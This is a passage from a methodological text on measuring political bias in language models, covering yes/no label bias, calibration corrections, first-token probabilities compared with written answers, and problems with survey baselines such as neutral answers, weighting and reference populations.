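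Neutrality could still matter for political questions. Haller and colleagues discarded the politicians' neutral answers but forced the models to say yes or no. If a model says "no" when it is neutral, the bias score compares that neutral answer with answers from politicians who all took a side.

### Why settled questions hide the effect

The form of a question has little room to change an answer that is already near 0% or 100%. Huang describes this with the formula

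p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(stance ± m) / s))

The stance comes from a separate set of ratings on numerical scales, m is the model's susceptibility to the question's form, and s determines how gradually its answers change from no to yes as the stance rises. The plus sign gives p₊ and the minus sign gives p₋.

Suppose m is −0.2 and s is 0.2. If the stance is 0, p₊ is 27% and p₋ is 73%, a pull of −0.46. If the stance is 0.8, they are 95% and 99%, a pull of only −0.04, although the susceptibility is the same. A model can therefore pass a flip test on questions where its stance is strong and fail on those where its stance is near zero. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had a pull near zero, but only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and the fit suggests that its preferences for "no" and for the first option were large and cancelled each other out.

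Huang tested the formula by predicting the results of ten new dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5. The predicted word term averaged −0.44 and the observed one −0.49, but the correlation between prediction and result across individual dilemmas was only 0.20. A bias score belongs to one question, so it needs a flip test on that question, and an average from other questions isn't a good substitute.

### Do models prefer "no"?

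People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence or yes-saying. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10%. Human baselines can therefore contain yes-saying too.

Braun tested five models for the same tendency, using nine classification tasks built from legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of each question offers two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions ask whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees.

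In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question made all five models choose the second option more often, by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 items when that option had a name such as "Void", and said "no" to 2,145 when asked about the first option. When asked whether they disagreed, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement, but finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

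The comparison for the "disagree" question doesn't support this conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,129 times. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than expected.

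We can apply Huang's formula to Braun's counts by treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair. Positive numbers indicate a tendency to answer "yes".

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

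By this measure, four of the five models favoured "yes" in English and all five did in Polish. A pull of 0.20 to 0.30 would raise the probability of a "yes" on a single question by 10 to 15 percentage points, which looks similar to the estimate for people. But the models were tested on classification tasks with correct answers, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The rise in "no" on the plain yes/no questions may have come from the neutral version, which always listed the two options in the same order. A preference for the first position would have inflated the count for the option listed there and made "yes" look rare in comparison. Braun used one prompt per version and didn't reverse the order, so the data can't confirm this.

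An earlier experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), also gave mixed results. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues rewrote 176 two-option questions from American opinion polls as yes/no questions that suggested the first option. The share of answers for that option rose significantly in six of nine models, by up to 18.5 points in Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B. It fell by 11.9 points in Llama 2 13B and didn't change significantly in two chat models.

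Many of the rewritten questions began with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree", which Braun criticises because it isn't always clear whether "yes" or "no" expresses agreement. The models also reacted to changes that don't affect people. When Tjuatja and colleagues scrambled the letters inside words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to these questions moved by 28.7 points, about five times as much as when they added the suggestion to agree. A shift in the same direction as people's answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has a human-like habit.

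Questions with known answers give a cleaner test, because researchers can make "yes" the right answer exactly half of the time. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models on such questions and found a moderate preference for "no" in all of them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on logic questions containing words such as "probably" and "might". Most of the models had a fixed preference, for "yes" in some and for "no" in others.

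The direction of the preference, toward "Yes" or "No", therefore depends on the model and the prompt, so researchers have to measure it each time. Otherwise, if a model votes No in most referendums, they could interpret a preference for the word "No" as a political view.

### Three ways to subtract label bias

Once researchers have measured a preference for an answer word, they can try to remove it from the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called contextual calibration. They replace the question with a content-free input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and treat the resulting probabilities as the model's preference for each answer word. They then divide the probabilities for the real question by the content-free ones and rescale.

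Suppose a model gives "yes" 30% and "no" 70% on the empty question, and 45% and 55% on the real one. Dividing the real probabilities by the empty ones gives 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.50 for yes and 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79 for no. The corrected yes-probability is 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.79), or 66%, so the correction turns a slight lean towards no into a clear lean towards yes.

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, uses real questions instead of an empty one. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, subtracts averages in the same way but calculates them from a separate set of questions in which each answer is correct equally often. About 100 questions are enough for a stable correction.

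Bhatt and Ivanova compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for their yes/no questions, with gains in percentage points.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
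| Reading comprehension | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| Properties of things | Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday knowledge | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Everyday knowledge | Instruction-tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The base model gained far more accuracy than the instruction-tuned one. On reading comprehension, RBCorr reduced the base model's deficit from 27.6 points to 0.8, so a preference for one answer accounted for nearly all of the difference. On questions with four options, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by as much as 14 points.

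Corrections seldom work outside the setting that produced them. Bhatt and Ivanova applied each correction to another model, another prompt format or another set of questions, and counted it as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Corrections succeeded in 10.42% of cases with another model, 10.42% with another prompt format and 21.93% with other questions, even though only one changed at a time. A correction for political questions therefore has to come from the same model and prompt, and probably from similar questions.

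Temperature scaling addresses a different problem, which is probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 50%. It can correct these by fitting a temperature to questions with known answers, but it never moves a prediction from one side of 50% to the other. The usual method requires visible probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by adding a chosen amount to one answer's raw score and checking whether the model's answer changes. This works only where the provider lets users adjust individual tokens' scores.

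### Can these corrections remove real opinions?

Bhatt and Ivanova can treat an average lean towards "no" as an error because half of the right answers are yes. On opinion questions, people may not answer yes half the time. Suppose 80% of people accept each of ten statements and a model predicts 80% for all ten, so its bias score is zero on every statement. Batch calibration would subtract the average and change these accurate predictions to 50%, creating a bias score of −30 on every statement.

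Correcting each statement separately, with the respondents as the batch, would be even worse. It would pull the average prediction towards 50% on every statement, so the score would mostly measure how far the respondents' answers were from an even split.

Contextual calibration doesn't depend on balanced answers, but the empty question it uses may not be neutral. If a prompt asks whether the model agrees with "N/A", "no" is a reasonable answer because there is nothing to agree with. Dividing by the probabilities from that prompt would then push every real answer towards yes.

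RBCorr suits Questionnaire Modeling better than questions about a model's own view, because Questionnaire Modeling has right answers, which are the ones each politician gave. A researcher could select equal numbers of yes- and no-answers from other questions in the survey and calculate the correction from those. The set would also need political balance. Many of the 60 Swiss policy questions propose something the left supports, so a model that overestimates support for the left would predict "yes" too often on them. The correction would then treat this error as a preference for the word "yes".

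Suppose a model overestimates support for left-wing positions by 10 points, and "yes" is the left-wing answer to every calibration question. The correction subtracts about 10 points from all its yes-probabilities. The score then changes from +10 to about 0 on a left-wing statement, which hides a real political bias, and from −10 to about −20 on a right-wing statement. Preventing this would require "yes" to be the left-wing answer to half of the calibration questions and the right-wing answer to the other half.

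### Averaging a statement with its opposite

A flip pair for the target question avoids much of this difficulty because it needs no right answers. The researcher asks about a statement and its opposite, then averages the probability of "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the yes-share for the opposite statement is 1 − h, as before, the two bias scores are enough:

corrected score = (score on the statement − score on its opposite) / 2

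effect of the answer word = (score on the statement + score on its opposite) / 2

For example, 89% of the Swiss politicians accepted the statement on digitalisation. If a model gives "yes" 60% on the statement and 30% on its opposite, the scores are 60 − 89 = −29 and 30 − 11 = +19. The corrected score is half the difference between them, −24, and the preference for "no" accounts for the remaining −5 of the −29. Unlike batch calibration, this method does not change an accurate prediction. If the model gave "yes" 89% on the statement and 11% on its opposite, both scores and the correction would be zero.

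The Swiss experiment didn't include opposites, so it offers only a rough check for label bias. "Yes" is the left-wing answer to some of the seven statements and the right-wing answer to others, so a general preference for "no" would tend to make a model's average signed score negative. The average was −9.9 points for the smallest instruction-tuned Llama, but the standard error was about 14 points, too large to conclude much from it.

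Huang's results give some support to averaging. Stances calculated from balanced yes/no questions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the decisions that models wrote in their own words. But a correlation shows only that the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly. The predictions could still be too high or too low, which would change the bias score.

Averaging doesn't remove a pull towards 50%, and it removes the effect of position only if the researcher also reverses the order of "yes" and "no". A true opposite can also be hard to find. Someone who thinks that punishing criminals and reintegrating them matter equally would reject both the statement that punishment matters more and the statement that reintegration matters more. The safest opposite is a plain denial of the original statement.

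Even plain denials with the same meaning can produce different answers. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions that used a negative adjective, such as "incorrect", and questions that used "not correct". One possible reason is that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound as if the speaker expects a yes. A researcher who uses only one denial could therefore replace one effect of wording with another. Using several and reporting the corrected score for each would show whether the result depends on the wording.

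## Comparing token probabilities with the answers models write

The bias score depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of a model's reply. The probability of "yes" can differ from the share of replies that say yes, because many replies begin with neither word. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 6% of the time, with "No" 4% of the time, and otherwise with a phrase such as "Sure" or "This is a complex issue". If a fifth of those other replies say yes and the rest say no, 24% of all replies say yes, but the normalised yes-probability is 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%.

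### How often the first token and the text disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, first demonstrated this problem on survey questions. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 questions about public issues from American opinion polls, with the options in ten different orders. For each reply, they compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in writing. To identify the written choices, they trained a classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

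The most probable option letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement. The 7B model refused to answer about half of the questions, but one option letter was still the most probable each time, so the first-token method recorded an opinion that the model never expressed. Many other mismatches occurred because chat models often start with a pleasantry instead of an option letter. Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models.

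Showing the model an example helped less. When Wang and colleagues included a dummy question with the answer "C" in the prompt, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples don't suit opinion questions, which have no correct answer to demonstrate.

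The first of these problems affects Questionnaire Modeling less. After 60 questions with one-word answers, a model will probably reply with one word too, so the first token and the text should nearly always agree. The second problem still applies, since the last example strongly influenced the scores in the Swiss experiment. When questions are asked without examples, the main problems are that the model may refuse or begin with an opening phrase.

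*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the mismatch indicates when first tokens are unreliable. It used exam questions with known answers. Gemma 7B had a mismatch of 56.8%, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token but 50.8% by written answer. The model usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the third token, which helped only slightly. Gemma's written answers also changed less than its first-token answers when the options were reordered. For Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch of 10.2%, the two methods were about equally accurate and equally stable.

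A mismatch rate doesn't directly give the error in the bias score, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers validating a bias score should therefore compare the yes-shares as well as the individual answers.

### Eight ways of getting an answer

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of methods, with 32 million simulated responses. Each prompt described a real survey respondent by characteristics such as age, religion and party, and the model predicted that person's answer. Their experiment is therefore closer to Questionnaire Modeling than a test of a model's own opinions would be, but it included no yes/no questions. Three of the four surveys asked about vote choice, and the fourth asked for five-point ratings of social changes.

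They tested eight methods, which fall into three families:

- Token-probability methods read the probabilities without having the model write anything. Besides the plain first-token method, this family includes the two variants described earlier, blocking all other tokens and starting the reply with "My answer is".
- Restricted generation has the model write its answer in a format that the software enforces. The model either picks an option, reasons briefly and then picks one, or states a percentage for every option.
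- Open generation lets the model write freely. The same model then reads its own reply and either picks the option that the reply expresses or assigns a percentage to each option.

The table shows how much each method changed accuracy relative to first-token probabilities, in percentage points. The last column, which covers models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, gives the agreement between answers when the same question appeared in four layouts, with the options written out or labelled with letters, and in the original or reverse order. An agreement of 1 means the answer never changed, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

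| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement across layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | – | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Other tokens blocked | +6.0 | +13.8 | −7.3 | −2.9 | 0.53 |
| After "My answer is" | +0.9 | +14.2 | −3.9 | −2.2 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +10.2 | +29.8 | +11.6 | +0.6 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning, then choice | +11.0 | +28.9 | +5.5 | +3.0 | 0.69 |
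| Stated percentages | +7.9 | +28.8 | +10.5 | +0.1 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then choice | +10.0 | +26.6 | +7.6 | +1.9 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then percentages | +9.6 | +26.3 | +6.1 | +1.0 | 0.69 |

Methods that had the model write an answer were more accurate on all four surveys, though on the 2025 German survey only the gain for restricted choice was statistically significant. Ahnert and colleagues therefore recommend against using token-probability methods to simulate survey answers.

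The biggest gains reflect the weakness of the first-token baseline as much as the strength of the alternatives. On the 2017 German survey, Llama 8B's estimated first-token accuracy was 8.8%, lower than random guessing among nine options. First-token methods often returned no valid answer, especially with reasoning models, and invalid answers were counted as wrong. Part of the gap therefore comes from missing data, which should be much rarer with a yes/no question asked after 60 examples.

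Agreement also depends on model size. Among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, first-token answers agreed more across layouts (0.34) than restricted choices did (0.18). This comparison leaves out results with more than 10% invalid answers, so it may not cover the same models and surveys for each method. But the larger models' agreement of 0.27 is very low. If a bias score depends on whether the options have letters, it is hard to interpret as a measure of opinion bias.

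### Why stated percentages match populations

The bias score concerns a group's average answer, so predicting the group correctly matters more than predicting each person. Ahnert and colleagues tested group predictions by averaging the predictions within subgroups, such as women or the residents of one state, and comparing them with the real distributions of answers. Stated percentages were the best method across the pooled surveys. Compared with first-token probabilities, they reduced the total variation distance by 22 points on the 2017 German survey and 30 points on the 2025 one, though three other methods did slightly better on the 2025 survey. On the American vote, only stated percentages had a smaller estimated error than first-token probabilities, but the 3-point difference was not significant.

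One reason is probably that picking the most likely answer for each person overstates the majority's share of the group. If 60 of 100 voters with the same description voted for Clinton and 40 for Trump, a model that has to pick one option does best on each voter by picking Clinton, but this puts her share at 100% instead of 60%. A model that gives each voter a 60% probability of voting for Clinton gets the share right.

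Token probabilities could in principle also express uncertainty about an answer, but in instruction-tuned models they are often close to 0% or 100%. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that writing out an answer is more like the tasks these models were trained on during instruction tuning, whereas their token probabilities align poorly with how people answer. The percentages that models stated in their written answers also had the best individual calibration, meaning they came closest to the right level of certainty about each respondent.

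A researcher could compute a bias score by replacing the normalised yes-probability with the percentage chance of "yes" that the model states. This would also work for models that don't return token probabilities. However, it would measure something different, because the model would be estimating how likely a person is to say yes rather than continuing that person's questionnaire. Most base models also can't reliably follow the instruction to state a percentage. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) provides software that can switch between these methods, which makes it fairly easy to report both. Ahnert is also an author of that work, and its comparison of methods uses the same 32 million responses, so it doesn't count as independent support.

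### Direct and step-by-step answers

Written answers depend on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding, like a temperature of zero, always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Libovický compared the two methods on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model either gave a number directly or first justified its answer step by step.

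The table shows the mean squared distance from the average American answers, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the distance between the American and British averages is 0.009, and the distance between the German and Iranian averages is 0.069.

| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
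| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling, with nothing else changed, reduced the distance for Mistral's step-by-step answers from 0.188 to 0.022. The square roots of these distances correspond to typical errors of 43% and 15% of the scale. A researcher using the greedy answers would conclude that Mistral is further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans, while one using the sampled answers would conclude that it is fairly close to Americans.

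Sampling brought the answers closer in all eight comparisons. A greedy reply follows one line of argument to one number, which may not be typical of what the model writes. The benefit of step-by-step answers is less clear. With sampling, they reduced the distance for three models but more than doubled it for EuroLLM, from 0.059 to 0.125.

Libovický recommends step-by-step prompts and at least 100 samples. His estimates of the squared distance needed about that many samples to stabilize, while most of the earlier sampling studies he reviewed used 1 to 10. Given the result for EuroLLM, his advice on sampling has stronger support than his advice on step-by-step prompts.

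People's answers to different questions are correlated, and Libovický measured whether the models' answers were correlated in the same way. Even in Mistral's best result, its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are. Its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Neither averages nor a bias score, which covers one question at a time, would show this difference.

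### Where to read the answer of a reasoning model

When a model reasons before answering, its first token is part of the reasoning. Researchers can learn almost nothing about the answer from the probability of "yes" at that point, so they have to measure that probability at a later token.

Researchers can switch the reasoning off if the model allows it. The result then describes the model without reasoning, which may not be how people use it.

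The other option is to read the probability of the first token after the reasoning, when the answer may already be settled. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. After reasoning, an answer's probability increasingly reflected whether the answer agreed with the reasoning the model had written, and became a worse guide to whether the answer was right. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained a good guide.

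Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when a model's answer becomes fixed during its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer and recorded the answer's probability. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest jump in probability from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in that model and after 13% to 23% in a version of Gemma 4. The reasoning after the jump hardly changed the answer. But they kept only cases where reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, and all the tasks were in mathematics, logic and science. The probability may well change less abruptly when a model reasons about an opinion question.

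Each reading of the token probabilities covers only one line of reasoning, so a researcher has to sample several, and the probabilities then add very little to the written answers. In the earlier example, the model's probability of "yes" after reasoning is 99% in 60% of runs and 1% in the others. With ten runs, averaging the probabilities gives a standard error of 15.2 percentage points, and counting the written answers gives 15.5. For a reasoning model, losing access to token probabilities therefore matters much less than it seems, as long as the researcher can run it repeatedly.

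The evidence on whether reasoning improves survey predictions is mixed. Ahnert and colleagues tested two Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning and scored the predictions with F1, an accuracy measure that here weights every answer option equally. Reasoning lowered F1 by 2 to 6 points on the German surveys and raised it by 3 to 4 points on the American attitude questions. Some of the losses may come from invalid answers, which were more common with reasoning. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between direct and step-by-step prompts, but the step-by-step answers were heavily concentrated on a few options.

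Training may change this. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes training models to reason about policy questions by rewarding them when their answer matches the one a real person gave in a survey. According to its title, this improves alignment with people's opinions. That would be consistent with the other results if ordinary reasoning, developed mostly on problems with correct answers, doesn't train models to predict people's answers.

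Reasoning can also change a model's measured politics. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off on the Political Compass. With thinking on, the results varied less across prompts and moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. Each mode ran at its own recommended temperature, so reasoning may not account for all of the shift. The smaller spread doesn't prove that the measurement is more accurate, because the results also shifted left.

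### The case for letting models write

Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should test models the way people use them, and people seldom give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each of the 62 Political Compass propositions in ten ways, for example as a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in 99% to 100% of the cases checked.

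On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction.

Röttger and colleagues also report that both models gave more right-leaning and libertarian answers when writing freely. Their percentages are consistent with 4 of 6 changed economic answers moving right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral, which is weak evidence of an economic shift. The one-way shift from agreement to disagreement is much clearer and suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed. In a yes/no test, the same effect could produce a positive bias score on statements from across the political spectrum.

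Free-text answers are also unstable. Mistral agreed with 10 of the 62 propositions in some writing tasks and disagreed with them in others, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 13. The figures for rephrased multiple-choice prompts were 14 and 23, so the free-text answers were more consistent, though the instruction to take a side may have pushed the models into positions they would otherwise have avoided. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, even for open-ended answers.

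A newer comparison found a smaller difference. Debevc and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write an answer and then choose the option that fitted it. Compared with reading the option probabilities directly, this moved the average result by 0.65 points on the economic axis and 0.72 on the social axis. Neither shift was clearly different from zero, but with only 12 matching prompts per model, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Where both the written answer and the chosen option were clear, they agreed in 95% of cases, but in only 75% for the smallest model.

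Researchers usually defend single-token tests on the grounds that they take little computing time and are repeatable. Ahnert and colleagues found that open generation took orders of magnitude more computing time. But restricted choice was also fast, so computing time alone isn't a reason to prefer token probabilities unless the researcher needs many samples per respondent. Debevc and colleagues point out that reading probabilities is repeatable because it involves no random sampling and no text to interpret. This is a solid advantage when researchers run the model on their own computers, but a weaker one with hosted models, whose probabilities can change between requests.

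Single-token tests are easier to justify for base models, whose free text often strays from the question. Wang and colleagues explain in their follow-up that this made ranking the probabilities of the permitted answers a reasonable way to test these models. Ranking also allows the same measurement before and after instruction tuning, as in the Swiss experiment.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their further-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished human texts from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A poor answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant information. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, base models adjusted their answers too little and most of the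 further-trained models adjusted them too much. If survey questions produce the same pattern, a change in the bias score after instruction tuning could partly reflect a change in how strongly the model reacts to evidence.

For instruction-tuned models, a researcher can check the token probabilities against written answers with modest effort. The model writes one full reply for each respondent. The researcher sorts the replies into yes, no and neither, using a classifier tested on hand-labelled replies, and compares the yes-share with the average normalised yes-probability. With 192 clear replies, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points. A larger gap would mean that the bias score describes the first token better than it describes what the model writes.

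## Comparing model probabilities with survey records

Any error in the observed yes-share carries over to the bias score with the opposite sign. If a survey puts the yes-share 5 points too high, every model tested on that question scores 5 points too low. The error doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same question, but it can make an unbiased model look biased.

### Turning a seven-point scale into yes and no

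Most of the Swiss politicians presumably rated the seven target statements in German, French or Italian, while the models got an English version. The answer formats also differed, so Haller and colleagues converted the politicians' seven-point ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral midpoint.

The published accuracies show how many politicians this removed from each statement. If all 192 answered every statement, the number ranges from 7 on state security to 28 on parenting. The table shows the share of yes-answers for three statements under three ways of treating the neutral answers.

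| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Neutral dropped | Neutral counted as not yes | Neutral split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalisation | 152 | 21 | 19 | 88.9% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Parenting | 49 | 28 | 115 | 29.9% | 25.5% | 32.8% |
| Environment | 92 | 15 | 85 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% |

The instruction-tuned 70B Llama predicted about 90% yes on digitalisation. Its bias score, the predicted minus the observed percentage of yes-answers, is +0.9 if neutral survey answers are dropped, +10.6 if they count as not yes, and +5.2 if they are split evenly between yes and no. On the environment, whether a majority of parliament agreed depends on how neutral answers are treated.

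A yes/no question would have forced the neutral politicians to pick a side, so none of these figures is the share who would have said yes to one. On digitalisation, that share could be anywhere from 79% to 90%. The 60 policy questions don't have this problem, because they offered only "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no".

Neutral answers matter more when they are common. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered the 2022 General Social Survey, given six characteristics such as age, education and party. One item asked whether respondents agreed that vaccines are safe. A quarter of them gave a neutral answer, but the models almost never predicted one. Here are the results for two of the models, with the gap between predicted and actual agreement calculated both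 ways.

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Gap, neutral kept | Gap, neutral dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 70% | 26% | 4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | +30 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% | −9 | −30 |

GPT-5.4-mini scores much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when neutral answers are included, and much better when they are dropped. Dropping them raises the human yes-share from 70% to 95%, which hides GPT-5.4-mini's failure to predict any doubt. A researcher who collapses a scale into yes and no should therefore report how many people were neutral and what the score would be with them included.

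Folding also discards how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 people agree slightly with a statement and 40 disagree strongly. The yes-share is 60%, but the average on a scale from 1 to 7 is 3.4, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint.

### Members of parliament as a stand-in for voters

Haller and colleagues assume that elected politicians represent the Swiss electorate. This is plausible for the overall balance between left and right, since voters chose the politicians, but less so for single statements. People may vote for a party because of its position on pensions and disagree with it about digitalisation.

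If the model's predictions stayed the same, changing the reference population would shift the score by the difference between the two yes-shares:

score against voters = score against parliament + parliament's yes-share − voters' yes-share

Suppose 75% of Swiss voters accepted the statement on digitalisation (an invented figure). The 70B model's score of +0.9 would become +14.8.

Scoring the model on voters requires new predictions based on questionnaires that voters filled in, because each current prompt contains a politician's questionnaire. Subtracting the voters' yes-share from the existing predictions would test whether the model can predict voters' answers from politicians' answers, which is not the task it was given.

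American polls give an idea of how much the choice of group can matter. Bang and colleagues used each poll's overall result to predict the results for twenty groups within it, defined by characteristics such as party, ideology and 2024 vote. The overall result was as accurate as asking 15 members of the group. On an evenly divided yes/no question, a random sample of 15 people has a typical error of √(0.25 / 15), or about 13 points. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result was as accurate as asking 179 people, which gives an error of about 4 points.

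Using survey answers from one party's supporters instead of the whole public could change a score by an amount larger than six of the 405B Llama's seven scores. Using answers from women alone would usually change it little.

### Yes-saying, weights and old answers

Even with the right population, the observed yes-share can differ from the share of people who actually agree. One reason is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, for which Braun cites an estimate of about 10%. If one person in ten agrees with everything and the rest are evenly divided, 55% will say yes to a statement (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), and 55% will also say yes to its opposite.

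Averaging a statement with its opposite can give the wrong result if the survey asked only one version and the researcher assumes the yes-share for the other. Suppose 55% of people would say yes to each version, and a model predicts 50% for both. The model's score on the first version, predicted minus observed, is −5. If the researcher assumes a yes-share of 45% for the opposite, the score there is +5, and the corrected score (the first score minus the second, divided by two) is −5. With the real 55%, both scores are −5 and the corrected score is zero, which is right because the whole gap comes from the word "yes". Survey researchers can find the real figure by splitting the sample randomly in half and asking each half one version.

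Whether yes-saying is an error depends on how the score will be used. A model that forecasts survey answers should include it, but a researcher comparing a model with public opinion should try to remove it.

Surveys also reach some people more easily than others. Response rates to American telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, according to figures cited in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026). Pollsters correct for uneven participation by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Santurkar and colleagues use such weights for their American baseline. The weights add up to 1, so the yes-share is the sum of the weights of everyone who said yes.

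The predictions need the same weights. Suppose 70% of a sample are graduates but only 40% of the population are, and 80% of graduates and 50% of other people say yes. The yes-share is 71% without weights and 62% with them. A model that gets both groups exactly right also averages 71% without weights. Subtracting the weighted yes-share from that unweighted average would give it a score of +9, all of it caused by the mismatch. The correct formula is

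bias score = w₁(p₁ − a₁) + w₂(p₂ − a₂) + … + wₙ(pₙ − aₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of respondent i.

Unequal weights also make a survey less precise. A rule from Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, which Bang and colleagues cite, accounts for this by dividing the number of respondents by a "design effect". With a design effect of 1.5, a survey of 1,000 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 667.

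Opinions can also change after the survey. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 questions that an American weekly poll repeated within five weeks, typically after 12 days. The earlier result predicted the later one as well as 286 random respondents would, with a typical error of about 3 points on an evenly divided question. Part of that error is sampling error in the earlier poll, so opinion probably moved less than 3 points. Over several years it can move much further. The Swiss answers date from 2023, so a model trained on later text might describe current opinion well and still get a large score.

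Different pollsters can also get different answers in the same week. Two of the polls that Parikh and colleagues used as benchmarks ran from 23 to 27 August 2024, one surveying adults online and the other likely voters by phone. The models' errors on Donald Trump's popularity were 5 to 10 points and depended on which poll was the benchmark.

### Right about the total, wrong about the groups

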